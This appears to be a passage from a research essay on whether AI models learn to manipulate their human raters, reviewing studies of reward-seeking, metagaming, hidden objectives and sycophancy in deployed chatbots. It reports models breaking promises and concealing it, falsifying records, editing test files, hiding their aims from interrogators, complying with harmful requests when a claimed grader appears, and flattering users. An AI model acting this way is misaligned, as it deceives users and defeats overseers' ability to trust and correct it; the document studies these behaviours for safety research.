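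A first experiment could compare returning raters with new ones in short discussions of factual questions whose answers the researchers know and the raters do not. If approval rose faster than accuracy only with the returning raters, that would be direct evidence that using returning raters encourages steering. The researchers would need the raters' consent and close monitoring, since the experiment might train a model to mislead the raters.

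## Tests of what models believe about their graders

Researchers have changed what models believe about automated graders and measured whether the models' behaviour changes to match. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model steers human raters more when it knows how they will score it.

A model that knows how it is scored might be able to steer its graders without first learning how through trial and error in training. Suppose the AI in front of the panel knows that five people will judge its reasoning after the last session, and has read enough about people to expect them to be lenient towards someone they like. It could then try charm in the first session, even if it had never been rewarded for charm. In the tilted-policy account of optimization strength, this would make steering more common in the starting model, so less optimization would be needed to make it frequent. Such a model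 could also adjust to a new panel with different tastes.

### Steering without awareness

A model can learn to steer its evaluators without any beliefs about its grader, because reward alone can reinforce steering. The recommender that learned to polarize its simulated users had no concept of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was trained on a boat-racing game and learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race.

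They do not count that agent as *reward-seeking*, a term they use for a model that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If told that only finishing counted, a reward-seeking model would head for the finish line, but the boat would keep circling because it has no way to use the information.

### How to change a belief

A model that aims to do what its developers intend and a model that aims for a high score behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, therefore used tests in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what someone else wants.

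The simplest test would describe a conflict between a grader and users in the prompt, but capable models may recognize this as a test. In one example, a model sided with users over a grader because it expected graders to reward that, though its choice alone would have looked like loyalty to users.

The researchers instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on invented memos, news articles and academic papers that treat a false claim as common knowledge. For a question of programming style, the procedure was as follows:

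1. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents in which the grader prefers one style, and about 4,600 in which a rival authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, because the model might simply have copied what it saw.
2. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on both sets.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
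4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style.

Let $R$ be the share of answers that use style $f$, let $G$ be the grader and $D$ the rival authority, and let $\neg f$ be the opposite style. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the rival's. The test includes a rival because a model may otherwise infer one party's wishes from another's. In early attempts without a rival, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favored a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it adopted the style.

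The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, every version sided with the party it had learned to please. On three other coding tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader.

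### A promise to a supervisor

The main results come from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Højmark and colleagues used *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved partway through training, from a stage that trained only capabilities, before any safety training. The results are therefore not for the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

In one test, the model has to finish a programming task that requires a particular file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it, so it can either keep its word or finish the task. Before the test, one copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. These are the shares of attempts, about 300 for each figure, in which the model broke its promise:

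| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise were about 68 times higher under the first belief than under the second, while the early checkpoint's were about twice as high. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify safety records to avoid a penalty.

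The late checkpoint already broke promises about as often before it read that the grader rewards finishing the task, as one would expect if it had assumed this from the start. Reading that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the behaviour, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Of the two checkpoints, the late one was the more honest when it believed the grader rewards honesty and the less honest when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task.

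The late checkpoint sometimes made the choice explicit in its written reasoning. In one attempt, it recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, which an honest answer would fail. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and did not tell the user.

### The trend over training

The researchers also measured the grader gap at four points in the training run, using three programming style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They used 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint and 14 coding tests.

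On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between pairs of these other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on the short programming tasks and in the promise test, but smaller and less consistent on longer coding exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

The researchers examined two possible explanations for the growth and found neither adequate. Later checkpoints might absorb documents better, or they might reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them. Better absorption would probably also have widened the gaps between the other parties.

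Another comparison used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with rewards for passing tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The grader gap on one style, averaged over the three rivals, rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating versions seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

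Højmark and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The trend comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short programming problems. Documents about one party may be more convincing than documents about another, which could distort the size of a gap, though not its growth between checkpoints. Fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended belief. The method also needed a lot of adjustment, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents did not work. More capable models might detect an implanted belief.

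Even so, this is the best evidence that ordinary training can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks its grader wants. It does not show that awareness is the cause, because the late checkpoint was also more capable and had received more optimization.

### What models write about their graders

Reading a model's reasoning is a more direct way to find out whether it thinks about its grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did this for the same stage of o3's training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, as when a player in a tabletop game uses knowledge their character lacks.

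Such reasoning became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and ability. In the alignment tests, the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of attempts at first and 20.6% later, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks. In the test with falsified records, the model's references to graders and oversight multiplied while its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning did not explain the increase.

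Reasoning more about graders did not reliably lead to worse behaviour. In one test, the model answered a survey privately and then gave a copy to a safety board, which could refuse it upgrades if the answers looked too power-seeking. Over training, the model reasoned more about what might earn reward, and in one attempt it wrote that it cared only about its grade for the conversation. Its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it had started.

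Safety training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the falsified-records test fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would stop the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not yet know whether the large fall in the first test means the model changed its reasons or just stopped writing them down.

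Models seem to leave some of their reasoning about graders out of what they write. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of attempts but acted to satisfy one in 39 to 42%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's shorter account, describes one such test. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data shows a grader that rewards even numbers, and the late checkpoint answers 4.

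Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Fable 5, whose unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Thinking about the grader may therefore have helped the model earn reward, though the fall could also be just a side effect of disturbing the model.

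### Tricks a model has only read about

To show that knowledge can replace trial and error, researchers need a model that uses a trick it has read about but was never rewarded for using. Marks and colleagues built one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

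Both groups first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases in the reward models that developers use. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to health advice that sends people to a doctor. Sheshadri and colleagues then had the model write several replies to each request, sometimes instructing it to maximize the reward model's score. They counted the biases each reply exploited and trained the model to prefer the replies with the highest counts over those with the lowest.

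This second stage left out five biases. The model had only read about those five, but it exploited them more often after the training. Learning to exploit some biases had apparently taught it to exploit others it knew of. An AI judged by a panel could likewise use methods of persuasion that it knows of but that no panel has yet rewarded.

But the model may have learned to do the odd things the documents described whether or not a reward model favored them. To check, the researchers gave it news articles reporting a new preference, for example for bullet points. Some versions attributed the preference to a reward model and others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Llama, the model used in the replication, adopted the reward model's preferences only slightly more often, and the difference could be due to chance. In the original experiment's model, a version of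 Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. So there is some evidence that the original model adopted preferences because they were a reward model's, but little evidence that Llama did.

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their model to hide its aim. Before this training, an automated interrogator could often get the model to admit that it was exploiting reward models, but afterwards it almost never did. Evaluators might therefore learn nothing by asking an AI whether it is tailoring its answers to please them. However, the researchers deliberately trained both the behaviour and the concealment, so the experiment shows that a model can learn them, not that ordinary training tends to produce them.

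### A user who claims to be a grader

Unlike the AIs in all these set-ups, the panel's AI would be talking to its graders. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested something closer to this in an additional experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. Most of the paper is about whether training a model to follow a set of rules protects it from later training that rewards breaking them. For this experiment, they used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, and did not first train it to follow the rules.

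Some of the requests began with a paragraph in which the user claimed to be John, one of the graders in the model's training. John said that he gave low scores to hedging and partial answers, and asked the model to keep the conversation secret from OpenAI. The model earned reward for answering harmful requests in full when they began with this paragraph, and lost reward for doing so otherwise. John did not exist, and an automated judge supplied the scores.

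Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without the John opener. Midway through training, it answered up to a third of the harmful requests that came without the opener. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the opener and under 1% of those without it.

The researchers then varied the opener by changing John to Maria, rewriting the paragraph without its trigger words, and having John add that he was off duty and the conversation was not being scored. In two other versions, the user denied being a grader. The harmful behaviour spread to similar openers, including the rewritten one, but less to the denials. The model had therefore learned to respond at least partly to the opener's meaning rather than its exact words.

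In the reasoning before 94% of the harmful answers, the model treated the grader's wish for full answers as a reason to comply. In the reasoning before 22% of them, it noted that the conversation might be a test. This resembles reward-seeking, but the training had rewarded compliance when a grader seemed to be present. A model with no initial tendency to cater to graders could have learned to use their presence as a cue, as the therapy chatbot did with a favourite colour.

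The result is at least as relevant to whether a model knows who is rating it as to whether it knows it is being trained. The model learned to behave very differently depending on whether it seemed to be talking to a grader, and it still looked safe on almost every harmful request without the opener. An AI trained on panel verdicts could likewise flatter panellists and argue plainly with everyone else, so testers who did not resemble panellists would miss the flattery. Developers could use the off-duty comparison by telling the AI that certain sessions do not count and checking whether it flatters less. But a capable model might not believe them, which is the reason Højmark and colleagues gave for not putting beliefs in the prompt.

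### From pleasing a grader to changing a rater

In all these tests, the grader has definite criteria, which the model either meets or doesn't. To steer a panel, an AI would also have to work out that the panellists' standards can change, and that changing them will raise its score soon enough to matter to it. None of these experiments gave the model a grader whose preferences it could change through conversation.

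The closest case is the pair of Redwood models that edited their own test files, since this changed the standard they were scored by, although editing a file is much simpler than changing what five people think about pigs. The researchers observed that training on this kind of cheating increased reward-seeking, but they did not show that a reward-seeking model is more likely to tamper with its grader.

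Awareness of the grader could matter either more or less with people than with automated graders. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on context. A model might reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training, but rely in ordinary conversation on habits that tend to satisfy users. A discussion with a panel may look more like ordinary conversation, at least until developers train on enough panel verdicts for the model to recognize it as a graded task. On the other hand, a model has read far more about how to win people over than about how any particular grading program works.

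Reward-seeking could even help if the panel reliably noticed and penalized steering, because an AI that believed this would have a reason to avoid it. The late o3 checkpoint broke only 9% of its promises when it thought honesty would be rewarded. But this good behaviour would last only while the AI expected steering to be penalized. It would have no such reason to avoid flattery that it expected panellists to miss, or to avoid steering in conversations that it thought nobody would score.

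How far ahead such an AI would look depends on why it wants approval. A model that cares only about its score on the current episode has no reason to win over a panellist for next month's episode. A model that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself, might care about every future verdict, even if training never rewarded its earlier remarks for their effect on those verdicts. Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish these motives, because both kinds of model do what they believe the grader rewards.

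The method could test steering more directly if the documents described how a rater's standards change. One copy of a model would learn that panellists who feel at ease early on judge more leniently later, and another that early warmth has no effect on later marks. Both would learn that the developers want plain argument throughout. If the first copy spent the opening session putting panellists at ease and the second went straight to the arguments, the difference would show that the model was acting on a belief about how to change its raters.

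## Reports from deployed products

Companies whose chatbots have millions of users can collect judgments for almost nothing, because people click a thumbs-up, leave a heart or keep talking. OpenAI and Meta have both described what happened when they used such reactions to train their models or choose between them. Nobody had designed these users to be gameable, and the companies wanted a product that people like. Their reports show that the pressure found in experiments also appears at scale and under ordinary commercial aims, but they are much less informative about its causes.

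### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

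The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed them individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Others involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use what it has retained about a person. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

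An invented example shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores flattery 0.5 below candour, while the thumbs signal scores it 1 above. If the primary signal has weight $w$ and the thumbs signal has the rest, flattery's overall advantage is

$$\Delta = -0.5\,w + 1\cdot(1-w) = 1 - 1.5\,w$$

At $w=0.8$ the advantage is −0.2, so training discourages flattery. A change that lowers $w$ to 0.7 raises the advantage to −0.05, which still looks safe. A second such change lowers $w$ to 0.6 and raises the advantage to +0.1, so training now encourages flattery. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, so its case may have worked differently.

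OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), earlier conversations and memory profiles made no significant difference to GPT 5.1, but Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the earlier conversation was synthetic and unrelated to the user. Part of the effect may therefore come from the length of the conversation. Agreement with users' political views rose only where the model could infer those views accurately.

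OpenAI missed the problem because none of its release checks measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given a new version with those of users on the old one, people who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on those reactions. The A/B test was an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied. It had the same weakness as the new training signal, since both measured whether people liked the replies.

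OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems such as deception or a bad personality can now block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testers.

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in future. This longer horizon would help if people tire of flattery. But people in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues grew more attached to warm chatbots even as they tired of them, so a measure such as return visits might reward attachment.

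### Optimizing for hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, published by Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

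| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model. The increase in hearts at the lower weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

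The goodbyes increased because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. The chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who were not leaving. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

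This test is the best evidence from a deployed product on optimization strength, because only the weight varied. A higher weight increased whatever behaviour earned hearts, including pointless goodbyes, as the tilted-policy formula predicts. However, the test included only two weights above zero and did not measure lasting effects on users.

Users also left hearts on only about one message in a thousand, so a 28% increase means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The reward model's training data counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, so it didn't distinguish users who found the cheerfulness irritating from users who never click anything. A small number of enthusiasts could therefore change the tone for everyone. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, users who sought validation had a similar effect when the other users did little to discourage agreement.

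### Reactions credited to the wrong reply

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta product, in which people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions of the underlying model over 15 months to raise engagement. The main reward in training came from a model that predicted trained annotators' preferences. The team also built models that predicted users' reactions, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

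The team concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often ignored an early clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. The models therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions.
- Thumbs-ups were common at the end of conversations, where people and characters thank each other and say good night. The models learned to reward this flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to the ChatGPT episode.
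- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role play and making images. A model could predict reactions by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
- Predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first two problems come from crediting a judgment of the whole conversation to the last reply alone. A panel's verdict would cause the same problems if developers credited it only to the final session. Short horizons are known to cause such problems.

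The fourth flaw would matter more in longer episodes. Nie and colleagues trained the model on single replies to fixed conversation histories, so it could not raise its score by first putting the user in a good mood. Training it over whole conversations with these predictions as the reward would have directly rewarded that strategy.

### The failure of version 12

The team's worst result came from version 12. A reward model based on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, based on conversations with internal testers, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day A/B test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, but those people used them 2.9% less. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

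Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to optimizing too hard against a reward model that was reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Engagement rose again in later versions, by as much as 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 11.2% in depth (how much active users did).

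Version 12 had learned to score well with its reward model without pleasing users, who used it less as a result. This is mildly reassuring, because real people did not share all of the reward model's weaknesses. But a fall in engagement exposes only the tricks that users dislike, so flattery that they enjoy would go undetected.

The team now uses two of the predictions, whether the user will continue the conversation and whether they will give a thumbs-up, as extra scores when ranking candidate replies. It then trains the next model to imitate the best candidates. Users' reactions also influence which models are selected through the A/B tests, which Nie and colleagues ran for every new version. Each training step covers one reply, while these tests compare whole models on a week of behaviour and score a model higher if its users come back on more days. This selection is probably weak, because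 only eight versions were launched publicly.

A chatbot's style may become warmer or more playful even if users' reactions did not reward the change. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns.

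### Conditions that arrived together

Several of the six conditions were present in each of these products:

| | GPT-4o update | Meta's hearts | *CharacterFlywheel* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' reactions | Reward from thumbs data, then an A/B test | Reward from predicted hearts, then an A/B test | Extra scores for ranking replies, and A/B tests |
| Returning users | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the A/B tests counted their visits |
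| Information about the user | Memory, changed in the same update | Up to ten turns of conversation | The conversation so far |
| Strength | Primary signal weakened | Weight on hearts varied deliberately | Too high in version 12 |

Only the hearts experiment isolates a single condition. OpenAI changed the feedback signal, memory and data in a single update and did not report how much each contributed. Meta changed the training data, the algorithm and features such as image generation between versions of its character model. Every version, including those used for comparison, had returning users, so nobody can tell what would have happened with only new users. None of the reports examines what information the models had about their own training.

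Live rating in the strict sense played a limited part. The hearts came from people who had talked with earlier models, as presumably did the thumbs data in the GPT-4o update. People who had just used the new model affected it mainly through the A/B tests, which influenced which version the company kept.

### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

Analyses of real conversations show what a company would reward if it trained an AI on approval alone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", using an automated classifier. A conversation has this potential if it could distort a person's beliefs, or if the person hands over moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI.

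Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Rates were much higher on personal subjects, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for at least one of these three.

The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average, and this was true for all three kinds of harm. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that were not really theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then written that "it wasn't me". When there were signs that users had actually adopted false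 beliefs, ratings were still above average.

Part of this reversal comes from the method, because the classifier often identified actual harm from users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Users also chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The study still shows that approval and later regret can diverge, which supports collecting some ratings after people see the consequences, as *RLHS* did in simulation.

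A reward model may not favor every kind of reply that users prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting from more answers did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, although the automated grader was noisy. The effect was small because this reward model, unlike the users, did not clearly favor such replies.

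Users also put pressure on the model. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they did not. A panellist who objects to an argument may likewise get agreement instead of a better argument. Anthropic trained its next model on invented conversations, with another copy of Claude as the grader. In a test on difficult past conversations, that model was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, though much else had changed between the models.

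### Pleasing users and changing them

In most of these findings, models satisfied tastes that people already had. Users left hearts on goodbyes before Meta trained a model to produce more goodbyes, and many of the Claude users had asked for a verdict or a script. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts alone cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

A/B tests do not settle this either. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people's prompts depend on earlier replies, so two versions of a model soon face different prompts even if their users were alike at the start. If a flattering version earns more approval in its fourth week, its users may have become easier to please, or they may have learned what to ask it for. A company could find out which by having both groups rate the same replies at the end. None of these reports describes such a comparison.

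*CharacterFlywheel* illustrates the same difficulty. A reward model trained on annotators' judgments up to September 2024 predicted about 61% of their choices in live chats from its latest batch of data. For three later batches, up to December, it did no better than chance. The annotators' standards may have shifted, but the chatbots they were comparing had also changed, and Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the conversations. Whatever the cause, a frozen reward model can go out of date within weeks, which gives companies a strong reason to keep retraining it despite the feedback loop this creates.

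In these reports, the users most like a changed rater are those who adopt a false belief. Sharma and colleagues found signs of this in 0.048% of conversations. In most of the conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, the distortion grew from turn to turn, as a user voiced a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Users who adopted a false belief gave high ratings, as influenced Bob did, and a steered panel could remain just as satisfied. But these users usually raised the suspicion themselves, and the study does not show that training had rewarded Claude for confirming it.
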